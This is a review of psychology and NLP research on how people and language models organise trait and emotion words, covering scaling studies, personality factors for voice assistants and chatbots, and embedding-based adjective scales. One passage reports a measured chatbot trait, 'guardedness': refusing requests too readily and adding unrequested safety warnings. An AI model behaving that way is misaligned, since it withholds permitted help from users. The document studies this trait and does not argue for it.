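In an example with a social axis and an intellectual axis, warm is at (1, 0), cold at (−1, 0), clever at (0, 1) and foolish at (0, −1). Ana gives the social axis a weight of 4 and the intellectual axis a weight of 1. Ben's weights are the reverse.

| Pair of words | Shared map | Ana | Ben |
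|---|---|---|---|
| warm and cold | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| clever and foolish | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| warm and clever | 1.41 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Ana judges warm and cold to be twice as far apart as clever and foolish, and Ben judges the reverse. A single map accounts for both answers, even though they seem to contradict each other.

INDSCAL fixes the direction of the axes if people's weights differ, whereas ordinary scaling leaves it open. If we turn the axes in this example by 45 degrees, one of them runs from warm and clever to cold and foolish. The contrasts between warm and cold and between clever and foolish are then each divided equally between the two axes, so the two distances are equal whatever Ana's weights are. Her distances are 4 and 2, so only the original axes can explain how she and Ben differ.

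A poor fit can also be informative, because no set of weights will fit people's judgements well if some of them organize trait words along an axis that the others do not use. When Japanese and Korean participants sorted 30 emotion words into groups, the same three dimensions appeared in both countries: pleasantness, social engagement and arousal. Pleasantness mattered most in both, but the Japanese gave more importance to social engagement than to arousal, while the Koreans were sensitive to arousal. Two groups of people can therefore have the same axes and still disagree about which words are closest, so a language model will probably differ somewhat from any single human map in the same way.

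### Maps from other languages

In *Conceptual Universals in Interpersonal Language* (1980), the anthropologist Geoffrey White compared terms for people and their conduct in A'ara, a language of the Solomon Islands, with terms in Oriya, from eastern India, and in English. Scaling gave similar maps in all three languages, with one axis running from solidarity to conflict and the other from dominance to submission. White suggested that any group of people has to deal with these two matters, because people's aims can agree or clash and one person can have more influence over another than the reverse.

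Solidarity is close to Rosenberg's social axis, but dominance is different from intelligence, since a bully can be dominant and foolish. The difference may come from the words as much as from the cultures, because a list of terms for how people treat each other would include few words like "scientific" or "industrious". White's second axis looks more like dynamism, the factor in the nine-language study that runs from "bold" to "timid". His maps are therefore good evidence that cultures share an axis for getting along with others, but weaker evidence that competence is the second axis everywhere.

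A. Kimball Romney, Carmella Moore and Craig Rusch measured the agreement more directly in 1997, with emotion words. NSF, the US agency that funded the work, summarizes their method in *Is an Emotion the Same by Any Other Name?* They chose 15 common terms with counterparts in English and Japanese, such as "anger" and *haragatatsu*, and students who spoke only one of the languages judged how similar the terms were in meaning. The main axes were pleasant–unpleasant and active–passive. The researchers plotted each student separately to compare variation between the languages with variation among speakers of the same language. A single shared model explained most of the variance, but some differences between the languages were too consistent to be chance.

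The largest differences involved "shame", "anxious" and "bored". "Shame" was more unpleasant than its supposed equivalent, *hazukashii*, but later research suggests that the translation caused this difference. When another group of Americans judged the same list with "embarrass" in place of "shame", "embarrass" fell closer to *hazukashii*. The maps were accurate enough to reveal a poor translation, but this also means that some apparent differences between cultures are really errors in matching the words.

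*The universality of the semantic structure of emotion terms* (Moore, 1999) reports the same pattern after the team added Chinese. The differences among the three languages were statistically significant but small. On a map of people rather than words, bilingual Chinese and Japanese students who did the task in English fell between speakers of their first language and native speakers of English. They seem to have learned part of the English pattern along with the vocabulary.

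Agreement is lower on longer lists than on fifteen common words, which are an easy test. When English and Korean speakers judged the similarity of 57 emotion concepts, their judgements correlated at 0.72, which leaves 48 percent of the variance unshared. Pleasantness was an important dimension in both languages.

People can share the axes of a word map without applying them alike. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared the feelings that English and Japanese speakers reported, and found more agreement on many specific feelings than on broad dimensions. Correlations between the groups exceeded 0.9 for many specific feelings, including fear, sadness and amusement. The correlation was 0.74 for how pleasant the experience was and about zero for how arousing it was, even though active–passive was one of Romney's two main axes. Heise similarly found that communities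 in Osgood's data agreed least about activity.

### Does the map describe people or words?

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade thought that a map on which "warm" is close to "helpful" mostly reflects what the words mean, rather than a tendency of warm people to be helpful. Their systematic distortion hypothesis, which they set out most fully in 1980, concerns ratings made from memory. A camp counselor who has to rate how often a boy sought attention can't recall every occasion. But she remembers that he talked a lot, and "talkative" and "attention-seeking" seem alike, so she rates him high on both. Across many boys, the two ratings will correlate even if the behaviors do not.

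Tests of the hypothesis compare three tables for the same list of behaviors. The first contains correlations between behaviors that observers recorded as they happened, the second correlations between ratings from memory, and the third judgements of how similar the words are in meaning. If memory is accurate, the second table should resemble the first. In several data sets, Shweder and D'Andrade reported that it resembled the third much more closely. One of these came from a boys' summer camp in the 1920s, where Theodore Newcomb had counselors keep daily records of behaviors that people associate with extraversion. These behaviors were only weakly related in the records but much more strongly related in the counselors' later ratings of the same boys.

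In 1966, Frank Passini and Warren Norman had students rate classmates they had just met and had not spoken to. The ratings produced much the same five factors as ratings by people who knew each other well. The students can hardly have observed one another's conscientiousness, so the pattern must have come largely from their ideas about which traits go together.

Jack Block, Daniel Weiss and Avril Thorne replied in 1979 that the table of recorded behavior was not a fair standard, because the recorded behaviors often did not correspond to the rated traits and the records were too sparse to be reliable. Unreliable records make real correlations look weaker than they are. If two behaviors truly correlate at 0.6 and each record has a reliability of 0.3, the recorded correlation will be 0.18. Ratings from memory sum up weeks of contact, so this problem affects them less.

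In 1984, Daniel Romer and William Revelle also pointed out that observers in some of the studies had to assign each act to a single category. An act that was both friendly and talkative could count as only one of them, which lowers the correlation between the two. When Romer and Revelle let observers rate each act on several traits as it happened, the results looked much more like the judgements of meaning.

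The hypothesis also doesn't explain why two people who know the same boy tend to agree, at least to some extent, about whether he is talkative. A rater can infer from word meaning that a talkative boy is probably sociable, but she has to watch the boys to learn which of them is talkative. The critics' case seems strong enough to reject the claim that trait ratings contain little besides word meaning. But Passini and Norman's result still holds, and it shows that raters fill gaps with their knowledge of words when they have little else to use.

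### Comparing word meaning with trait use

Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, tested a milder alternative. They proposed that people's ideas about traits should resemble the way traits go together in descriptions of real people, but should be simpler. They chose 57 pairs of opposite adjectives to represent common English trait words and used these pairs as rating scales throughout. To collect descriptions of people, they had 157 students in Oregon rate themselves, and 126 students at Swarthmore College rate themselves, a person they liked and a person they did not like. To measure similarity in meaning, they had four judges rate how close each of the 114 adjectives was to either end of each scale.

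Versions of the Big Five appeared both in descriptions of people and in judgements of what words mean. Factors from the two kinds of data matched each other about as well as factors from two sets of the same kind. Tucker's phi, the measure of agreement between factors, averaged about 0.75 in each case, which is below the usual threshold of 0.85 for fair similarity.

The simplification depended on the judge. Two of the four marked most pairs of traits as unrelated, and their answers produced six factors. The other two saw connections between nearly all the traits, and theirs produced essentially three: agreeableness, conscientiousness and boldness. Another 47 people showed the same tendency. So even within one language, people differ in how many distinctions they make between traits, and an average map will suit some better than others.

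Judgements of meaning also produced a factor that did not reliably appear in descriptions of people. Peabody and Goldberg called it values, and its scales were honest–dishonest, moral–immoral and fair–unfair. People can evidently distinguish honesty from warmth when they think about the words, but when they describe someone they know, they tend to merge the two into a more general judgement of the person.

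How clearly a dimension stands out also depends on whom people describe. Agreeableness accounted for 13 percent of the variance among liked acquaintances and 11 percent among disliked ones, but 23 percent when Peabody and Goldberg combined the two groups. Much of its apparent size in the combined data came from the difference between people the students liked and people they disliked. Similarly, users who rate a mixture of pleasant and obnoxious chatbots will probably produce a bigger warmth factor than users who rate several polite ones.

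More than 200 adults and teenagers in New Zealand took part in a similar comparison, which used scaling for both judgements of meaning and descriptions of people. The list had 60 adjectives, six for each end of each Big Five factor. Some participants sorted the words into groups by meaning and picked out the most opposed groups. Others ranked the words along five contrasts, such as one from "careful" and "hardworking" to "lazy" and "sloppy". The groupings, opposites and rankings went into one map, with the axes fixed by a version of INDSCAL's weighting method. Twenty-four adults instead ranked the words by how well they described an acquaintance, which produced a separate map.

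The comparison paired the directions in the two maps that correlated most strongly, then the next strongest pair, and so on. The first four correlations were 0.90, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.53, and the fifth was too weak to count. The procedure makes agreement easier to find because it can rotate and stretch the maps, so the results are better evidence that the maps share relations between words than that they share main axes. The words also formed ten clusters that corresponded to the two ends of each Big Five factor, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the list consisted of words that were each strongly tied to a single factor.

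The largest axis of the meaning map was evaluation, followed by activity and then by something between potency and capability, with words such as "thorough" and "intellectual" at one end. These are roughly Osgood's three dimensions. The Big Five lay at an angle to these axes, with extraversion, for example, pointing mainly toward activity and agreeableness mainly toward evaluation. A single map can therefore support both descriptions, so finding evaluation in a model's trait words does not rule out the Big Five.

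Neither comparison can show whether Shweder and D'Andrade were right, because both compare words with people's impressions of people, and the distortion hypothesis predicts that those will agree. Only records of behavior can show whether the impressions are accurate. The question hardly arises for words like "talkative" and "quiet", since a person who talks constantly is talkative and not quiet by definition. But similarity judgements cannot show whether warm people are also honest, which is a question about people rather than about what words mean.

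### What a system can learn from text

A system trained on text learns about traits from what people have written, such as novels, references, gossip and reviews. The writers have already decided which trait words suit which people, and they may have filled gaps in what they saw with their sense of what the words imply. The system can therefore reproduce the human map of trait words by learning which words appear together, without observing anyone's behavior. This would be possible even if Shweder and D'Andrade were entirely right that the map is a poor guide to how people behave.

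People can learn how color names relate from the way others use them, even if they cannot see all the differences the names mark. When sighted people judge the similarity of color names, scaling their judgements gives the familiar color circle. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper found much of the same arrangement in the judgements of color-blind people. So it would not be very surprising if a language model's trait words formed a map like Rosenberg's. Such a map is evidence that the model has learned human usage, but not independent evidence that people behave as the map suggests.

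This is a problem for anyone who measures a chatbot's traits with ratings. Suppose engineers make a chatbot warmer, and raters then score it as more honest. The chatbot may have become more honest, or the raters may have inferred honesty from its warmth. A language model that scores the replies could make the same inference, because it learned the words from people who make that inference. To find out whether the chatbot became more honest, the engineers would have to count false statements in its replies before and after the change, without relying on anyone's general impression of it.

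## How people describe machines

Psychologists derived the Big Five from words for the ways people differ, and those words leave out anything that all people have in common. Ratings of acquaintances couldn't produce a dimension that runs from human to artificial, for example, because all the acquaintances are human. Descriptions of machines could produce that dimension, but they could also lack dimensions that matter for people. Users may not notice, for instance, whether a voice assistant is tidy or messy.

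### Ten factors for voice assistants

*Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2020) applied the lexical approach to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. A dictionary doesn't show which words people use, so the researchers collected adjectives in three other ways. In an online survey, 135 people each gave five adjectives for an assistant's personality, and together they gave 228 different ones. In a lab, 30 people asked Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant to do things such as play a song or tell a joke, then described each assistant in interviews that yielded 176 adjectives. The researchers found 383 in 30,000 app-store reviews of Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana.

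"Helpful" and "friendly" were the most common answers in both the survey and the lab, but the survey, lab and reviews had few other adjectives in common. Of the 626 different adjectives, only 28 came up in all three sources, while 493 came up in just one. In the survey, more than two thirds of the adjectives came from one person each. Users seem to have a few stock words for assistants and to improvise the rest. The reviews added words for faulty products, such as "laggy" and "clunky", that would not appear in a list of human traits.

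The researchers then added Goldberg's list of 339 adjectives for human personality, bringing the total to 870. That total implies that only about 95 of Goldberg's words were already on the list, so nobody describing an assistant had thought of most of the standard vocabulary of personality. Removing slang, difficult words and synonyms left 349 adjectives. The researchers recruited 744 people in the United States through a crowdworking site to rate the assistant they used most on these adjectives, using a four-point scale from "untypical" to "typical". A statistical rule for choosing the number of factors indicated ten, which together explained 49 percent of the variance.

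| Factor | Some of its adjectives |
|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, deceitful, cruel, clumsy |
| Dysfunctional | reckless, lazy, moody, inoperable |
| Serviceable | informative, capable, accurate, user-friendly |
| Unstable | nervous, depressive, rude, anxious |
| Approachable | peaceful, gentle, sincere, ethical |
| Social-Entertaining | humorous, playful, cheerful, warm |
| Social-Inclined | agreeable, willing, kind, friendly |
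| Social-Assisting | pragmatic, diplomatic, benevolent, meticulous |
| Self-Conscious | assertive, creative, proud, ambitious |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, fake, passionless |

Another 86 adjectives, a quarter of the list, did not clearly belong to any single factor.

Describing a chatbot as "warm but dishonest" is easier with these factors than with the two that Saucier and colleagues found in nine languages, where "kind" and "honest" are on the same factor. Here, "warm" is on one factor with "playful", "kind" is on another with "willing", "sincere" is on a third with "gentle", and "deceitful" is on a fourth.

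### Does the Big Five fail?

Völkel and colleagues concluded that the Big Five does not adequately describe these assistants, because their factors differed from it in both number and content. The difference in number is weak evidence, since it depends on how many factors the analyst extracts, here ten. The content overlaps with the Big Five more than the labels suggest. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Artificial Personality Model* that Approachable, Social-Inclined and Social-Assisting all resemble agreeableness. Völkel and colleagues link Unstable to neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, and Serviceable to conscientiousness. "Cheerful", "chatty" and "enthusiastic", which belong to Social-Entertaining, would fit under extraversion.

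Some of the ten factors overlap. Confrontational and Unstable correlate at 0.64, so they share about 41 percent of their variance, and most correlations among the favorable factors are between 0.2 and 0.45. Völkel and colleagues suggest that a second analysis might combine the ten into a few broader factors. One of these could well be a contrast between favorable and unfavorable, the most stable dimension in descriptions of people.

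Other correlations are harder to believe. Confrontational, which includes "abusive" and "deceitful", correlates at 0.27 with Social-Assisting, which includes "diplomatic" and "benevolent". This is probably because some raters marked nearly everything as typical. The average participant finished the survey in 17 minutes, or less than three seconds per adjective.

The four-point scale may have added to the problem. Presumably few people think Alexa is cruel, so nearly all ratings of "cruel" would be at the bottom of the scale. Words with such lopsided ratings can correlate simply because the same few raters rate them above the bottom. That might explain why Confrontational includes "messy" and "clumsy", which have little to do with confrontation.

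The choice of assistants limits the study more than the scale does. When people rate acquaintances, the ratings vary partly because each rater describes a different person. Völkel and colleagues had 744 raters and three fairly similar products. Two people may rate the same product, such as Alexa, differently because they have had different experiences with it. The ten factors therefore mostly describe how users' impressions of a few machines vary. A hundred assistants with very different manners might produce other factors, even with the same raters.

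The Artificial factor is still good evidence that the Big Five leaves something out. When the researchers asked about personality, people volunteered words such as "robotic" that don't fit any of the five dimensions. The factor is also nearly unrelated to Serviceable (−0.03) and Approachable (0.01), so people weren't just using these words to complain. But the study doesn't show that the human dimensions fail to apply to assistants. To show that, the researchers would have had to extract five factors from the adjectives that apply to both people and machines, rotate them toward the human ones, and report how well they matched. Their raters were all in one country, so the ten factors may not hold even for English speakers elsewhere.

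### What people think machines can feel and do

Someone who calls an assistant robotic may be describing its voice, or may doubt that it has a mind. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports a study of how people attribute minds to different things. Visitors to the researchers' website compared 13 characters two at a time, including a man, a baby, a dog, a frog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity, such as pain or planning. For example, one comparison was whether a five-year-old girl was more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. From 2,399 completed surveys, the researchers calculated each character's average rating for each of 18 capacities, then correlated the capacities across characters.

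People's ratings of different characters' minds varied along two factors, Experience and Agency. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, joy, consciousness and having a personality. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought. Experience accounted for 88 percent of the variance and Agency for only 8 percent, so a single scale from less mind to more would have captured most of the differences. The second factor was still useful because the two factors correlated most strongly with different moral judgements. How much people thought a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with Agency and only 0.22 with Experience. Reluctance to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency.

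Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that this method shows how people rank characters, not which capacities they think belong together. Most people would rank a dog above a robot for both hunger and joy, so the two capacities would correlate across characters even if nobody thought they had much to do with each other.

Weisman and her colleagues therefore had American participants judge a single thing on 40 capacities. In the first two studies it was either a beetle or a robot, because people disagree about what those can do. In the third, each person judged both. The fourth used 21 things, from an adult to a computer and a stapler, with one for each participant. All four studies produced the same three factors:

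- body, which included hunger, pain and tiredness
- heart, which included pride, guilt, understanding others' feelings and telling right from wrong
- mind, which included remembering, seeing, communicating and making choices.

When the researchers switched to Gray's method but kept their own 40 capacities, they got Experience and Agency again. Both results are therefore reliable, and they differ because the researchers collected and arranged the judgements differently. Osgood's ratings raised the same difficulty.

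Part of the body factor probably comes from the choice of a beetle and a robot. "Doing computations" loaded at −0.73 on that factor in the first study, so the factor partly separates animals from machines. The loading weakened to −0.40 when the study included 21 things, but the factor remained.

"Having a personality" belonged mainly to the heart dimension. People who thought a beetle or robot had a personality also tended to think it could feel pride and guilt. A question about a chatbot's personality may therefore puzzle someone who thinks the chatbot has no feelings. That person might still call its replies warm, meaning only that they sound friendly.

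Researchers later asked 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu similar questions about humans, animals and other things. Among both adults and children in all five countries, cognitive abilities formed a group separate from bodily sensations. Social and emotional abilities, which are the closest to warmth, were grouped with the body, grouped with the mind or formed a third group, depending on the culture. People in a country where emotion is seen as part of the mind may be more likely to believe that a machine that reasons well also has feelings. This would be worth testing with chatbots, because the five-country study examined which abilities people group together, not how they judge a particular machine.

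### Warmth, competence and discomfort in robots

Robot researchers often use a short questionnaire called the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, or RoSAS, which Colleen Carpinella and three colleagues published in 2017. It covers warmth and competence, and a third dimension, discomfort, which emerged from factor analysis. People indicate how closely they associate 18 words with robots. HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) lists them:

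| Warmth | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate, emotional | capable, responsive, interactive, reliable, competent, knowledgeable | scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful, aggressive |

The scale's developers define warmth as whether something intends to help or harm, but several of the warmth words mean something else. "Organic" suggests that a thing is alive, and "feeling" and "emotional" suggest that it has emotions, as in Weisman's heart factor. "Aggressive" does suggest an intention to harm, but the scale lists it under discomfort. Reviewers at the HRI Scale Database also judged that the final items do not capture the construct as the developers defined it. A robot can therefore get a low warmth score because people see it as a machine, even if they also see it as kind. None of the scale's 18 words is about honesty, so it can't show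 whether people separate honesty from warmth in robots.

By 2021, researchers in various countries had used RoSAS in more than 200 studies, but nobody had validated it in any language except English. Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary validation of the European Portuguese version*, tested it with 185 young adults in Portugal. The original structure did not fit the data, and several words did not belong to their intended dimensions. After testing seven versions, the researchers kept the three dimensions by cutting the scale to 11 words. They removed "organic" and "social" from warmth and kept only "competent", "interactive" and "responsive" under competence.

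This is modest evidence that the three dimensions hold outside English. As in the Mongolian study, the researchers tested the result on the same people whose answers they had used to pick the items. The participants rated robots as a category, and 84 of them had never interacted with one, so their answers may reflect films as much as any robot's behavior.

### Metaphors and ratings for chatbots

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month, for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and give a reason. They sorted the 11,790 usable metaphors into 20 common types with a clustering program, then refined the groups by hand. The most common were a tool (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent) and a robot (8 percent). Only 2 percent likened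 AI to a friend, and 0.5 percent to a thief. When free to choose, many people evidently describe what AI is for rather than how it treats them.

The researchers also scored every metaphor for warmth, competence and resemblance to a human. A metaphor counted as humanlike if a language model gave "he" or "she" a higher probability than "it" as a replacement for "AI", as with "AI is a teacher". For warmth and competence, another language model compared each metaphor with lists of words that people associate with high or low levels of each quality. Over the study period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 percent and the average warmth score by 41 percent, while the average competence score fell by 8 percent. Types of metaphor that were more humanlike also tended to be warmer (a correlation of 0.45), but they were not reliably more competent. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large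 Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split from an experiment with 115 users, in which a chatbot's warmth predicted how humanlike it seemed but its competence did not.

Some of the warmth scores look wrong. The complaint "It grinds my gears" and the description "Shoddy thief" both scored as warm, while one comparison of AI to a "forever friend" scored as cold. Nearly every type of metaphor, including tools and search engines, had a positive average. That average depends partly on where the scoring method puts zero, so it is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that Americans generally see AI as warm. The trend over time is more credible because the method stayed the same. It also fits the growing number of people who compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant. But Cheng and colleagues chose warmth and competence in advance,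 so their scores can't show whether these are the main dimensions people use to describe AI.

To find the dimensions people use to describe chatbots, Dregger and colleagues wrote 90 statements about a chatbot's behavior, covering seven traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, humour, honesty, artificiality and serviceability. In their first experiment, 172 people discussed films in German with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and then rated it. The clearest solution had six factors and explained 44 percent of the variance in the ratings. Agreeableness, conscientiousness, humour, artificiality and service orientation all appeared in some form. Extraversion did not appear as a separate factor, and its statements about positive energy were grouped with agreeableness.

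Honesty did not form a factor either. Statements about manipulation and control fell into one factor, which the researchers named Machiavellianism. These users apparently distinguished a pushy, manipulative chatbot from an unfriendly one, but they did not group manipulation with openness about the chatbot's goals or its use of data. A short conversation about films may give people few chances to catch a chatbot in a lie.

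The six factors are tentative, because 172 people are few for 90 statements. The participants also used five versions of the chatbot, three of which joked in different styles, so the experiment created much of the variation in humour. The researchers had included artificiality and serviceability because of Völkel's results, so finding them again is not an independent discovery. However, the factors would not have appeared unless people used the statements consistently. In a second experiment, 88 people watched a video of a chatbot handling a returned package, and their ratings produced no stable factors. In a third, a standard Big Five questionnaire for humans produced factors that the researchers could not interpret.

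Researchers have also asked language models to describe themselves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave models a questionnaire about behavior typical of chatbots, and their answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. According to Dregger and colleagues, the models' answers generally did not predict how human observers judged their behavior, so the factors can't replace people's descriptions.

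Contreras's observers did agree fairly well about guardedness, which means refusing too readily and adding safety warnings. Human ratings of it correlated at 0.63 with language models' ratings of the same behavior. Guardedness is a plausible dimension for chatbots, but an analysis of human acquaintances would probably miss it because few people refuse requests or give warnings often enough for it to stand out.

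### Comparisons between countries

Very little cross-cultural evidence exists on how people describe chatbots, and most of it is about how much people trust them or see them as human. Völkel's raters and Cheng's participants were in the United States, and Dregger's first experiment was in German. Researchers do not yet seem to have repeated Osgood's comparison for chatbots, using scales that people in each country supply.

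*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) is the broadest recent comparison and covers ten countries. Users in all ten often attributed human qualities to AI, but average levels differed between two groups of countries. People in countries culturally further from the United States tended to see AI as more humanlike, though with only ten countries the correlation of 0.52 could easily be chance (p = 0.127). Earlier research on robots and other machines suggests a similar pattern. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of researchers and the public, cites several studies suggesting that people in countries such as China and Japan are more likely to attribute minds to technology than people in the United States, Germany or Italy.

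*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) compares how people in seven Western countries view language models as a source of emotional support. The British had the highest average scores for perceived benefits, use and trust, followed by the Americans. The Dutch had the lowest, and the Germans, French and Spanish did not differ significantly from one another. Attitudes can therefore differ substantially between rich Western countries, so an American sample can't represent even the English-speaking world and Western Europe.

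These averages don't show whether people in different countries use the same dimensions. The British might trust chatbots more than the Dutch do, while in both countries people who find a chatbot warm also tend to find it honest. Two countries could also have identical averages for warmth and honesty, even though ratings of the two are correlated in only one of them. The averages are comparable only if the questions measure the same thing in every country and people everywhere are equally inclined to agree with statements.

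A proper comparison would also have to account for the possibility that a chatbot behaves differently in each language. Osgood's raters in Delhi and Tokyo judged roughly the same concepts, but a chatbot's Hindi replies may be more formal or more cautious than its Japanese ones. If the ratings differed, the researchers would need bilingual raters, or translations of the same conversations, to find out whether the difference came from the people or from the chatbot.

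## Adjective scales inside word embeddings

If a language model has learned the human map of trait words from text, part of that map may already exist in its word embeddings. A model first looks up each token in a table that gives a fixed list of numbers, the token's embedding. Unlike an activation, an embedding does not depend on the surrounding text, so "winter" has a single position in the embedding space, which researchers can compare with people's ratings of winter.

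*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) repeats Osgood's semantic differential using embeddings. For the human ratings, 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, rated words online on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale. The researchers dropped words that the models split into several tokens, along with scales that were redundant, noisy or short of antonyms. This left 301 words and 28 scales.

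### From antonyms to a direction

For each scale, the researchers picked ten pairs of antonyms with similar meanings, as good–bad and great–awful have. They subtracted one embedding from the other within each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them:

d = (1/10) Σ_j (a_j⁺ − a_j⁻) / |a_j⁺ − a_j⁻|

Here a_j⁺ and a_j⁻ are the embeddings of the two words in pair j. Averaging reduces the influence of any odd pair. A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its embedding and d, so "winter" scores high on beautiful–ugly if its embedding points in the direction from ugly words to beautiful ones. This gives a table of 301 words by 28 scales, with the same layout as the survey.

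This method grew out of work on older word vectors, which algorithms such as GloVe compute from how often words occur near each other. In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) tested whether such vectors could capture more than one kind of similarity. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are, and a single distance between their vectors can't represent both facts. They drew lines through GloVe space from "small" words to "large" ones, from "safe" to "dangerous" and so on, and compared the order of things along each line with people's ratings.

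Across 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals and size, the median correlation was 0.47, with results ranging from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities. The median fell to 0.18 when Grand and colleagues used only the "more" end of each scale, such as "large" without subtracting "small", and to zero when they used only the "less" end. Antonyms such as "large" and "small" have a lot in common because both occur in talk about size, and subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share.

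Agreement also varies for words that describe people. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared word vectors with surveys of beliefs about kinds of people, using 17 dimensions of social meaning. The two matched closely on average, but much better for gender than for race.

### Agreement about words and about scales

In Google's Gemma 3 models, embedding scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. Kozlowski and colleagues consider this a strong correspondence, given the measurement error in such ratings. But the embeddings evidently misplace quite a few words, because rating error can't explain most of the shortfall. Even if two raters typically correlated at only 0.1, averaging 24 ratings would be reliable enough for a perfect predictor to reach a correlation of about 0.85.

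The relations between scales matched the survey better. For the model with 12 billion parameters, the correlations between the 28 scales correlated at 0.82 with those from the survey. Using the model's whole vocabulary instead of the 301 words lowered this to 0.73. The cosines between the scales' directions, computed without projecting any words onto them, correlated at 0.76 with the survey's correlations.

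A model can misplace individual words and still relate the scales correctly, because each correlation between two scales draws on hundreds of words and some of the errors cancel. The comparison also leaves out the overall strength of the correlations, which was lower in the model than in the survey. The distinction between favorable and unfavorable words could by itself explain much of the agreement, since any system that makes it will tend to connect "kind" with "wise" and "healthy". Even so, the result is good evidence that the scales relate to each other in similar ways in the model and the survey.

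A model with 1,000 dimensions could easily keep 28 scales almost perpendicular, because two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.03. Many pairs of scales in Gemma had cosines below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3, and a lack of room does not explain that overlap.

### Vibrancy in place of potency

Principal component analysis gave a less complete match. Three components accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the variance in the models' scores on the 28 scales. If the scales were unrelated, three components would account for about 11 percent, or roughly 15 percent after including chance correlations among 301 words. The models' scores therefore reduce to a few dimensions, though the first three components accounted for more of the variance in the human ratings.

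| Component | Human ratings | Gemma 3 embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad–good and sick–healthy; "fraud" and "thief" opposite "graceful" and "peace" | bad–good |
| 2 | passive–active and slow–fast; "lazy" and "soft" opposite "sword" and "army" | blank–colorful and bland–savory; "plain" and "slow" opposite "spicy" and "fiery" |
| 3 | "plain", "chair" and "box" opposite "tornado", "child" and "puppies" | calm–excited and slow–fast; "calm" and "slow" opposite "rapid" and "danger" |

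Evaluation is clearly the main component in both the survey and the models, and the last component resembles activity in both. The middle component looks like potency in the survey, though its words support that reading more than its scales do. In the models, it is closer to what Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", which is a different quality from potency. A spicy dish, for example, is vivid but not powerful in the way an army is. Both analyses used the same words and scales, so the choice of words and scales can't explain the difference.

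Rotation might explain some of the mismatch, since potency could be spread over the model's second and third components. The researchers compared the components by their top scales and words, which doesn't show whether potency is spread this way. Some of those words also make the components look clearer than they are. "Calm" and "slow" name the ends of scales, so they would score at the extremes of any direction built from those scales.

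The pattern was similar but moderately weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Size alone evidently doesn't bring the embeddings closer to human ratings.

### Removing the overlap between directions

An engineer who wants to change one property at a time would prefer directions that don't overlap. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a way to separate them, called whitening. It rescales the space so that words vary equally in every direction, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) sets out:

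g = Σ^(−1/2) γ

In this formula, γ is a word's vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors, which records how widely they spread in each direction. Park and his colleagues used vectors from the table the model uses to convert its final activation into probabilities for the next token. Whitening shrinks the directions in which words vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. Directions for concepts that can vary independently should then lie at roughly right angles to each other.

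Suppose soft is the direction (0.89, 0.45) and kind is (0.89, −0.45), so their cosine is about 0.6. Suppose also that words spread twice as far along the horizontal axis as along the vertical one. Whitening halves the horizontal coordinates, so soft becomes (0.45, 0.45) and kind becomes (0.45, −0.45). The two are now perpendicular because whitening reduced the weight of the horizontal part they share.

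When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 percent, which would turn a correlation of 0.5 into 0.4. They argue that people's judgements draw on the variation the scales share, so removing it distorts the scales' meaning. This is plausible, since people tend to rate soft things as kind. However, whitening also magnifies directions in which words barely differ, and some of that variation is probably noise. The drop is evidence that the shared variation carries meaning, but the magnified noise may have caused part of it.

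### Making "winter" more beautiful

To test whether a model uses these directions, Kozlowski and colleagues changed the embedding of one word and measured how this affected the model's answers about it. In their main example, they moved "winter" toward beautiful on the beautiful–ugly direction. The prompt named two antonyms, such as "kind" and "cruel", and asked which one the model associated more with winter. The researchers supplied the start of the answer so that the next word would be one of the two. They recorded the probability of each word, scaled the two to add up to 1, and averaged the results over ten pairs of antonyms, with each pair presented in both orders.

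The researchers shifted the embedding for "winter" by 35 percent of its length, then scaled it back to its original length. In preliminary tests, a shift of this size was small enough that the model still wrote coherently and kept the word's basic meaning. After the change, the model was more likely to call winter kind, although the researchers had not deliberately moved the word along the kind–cruel direction.

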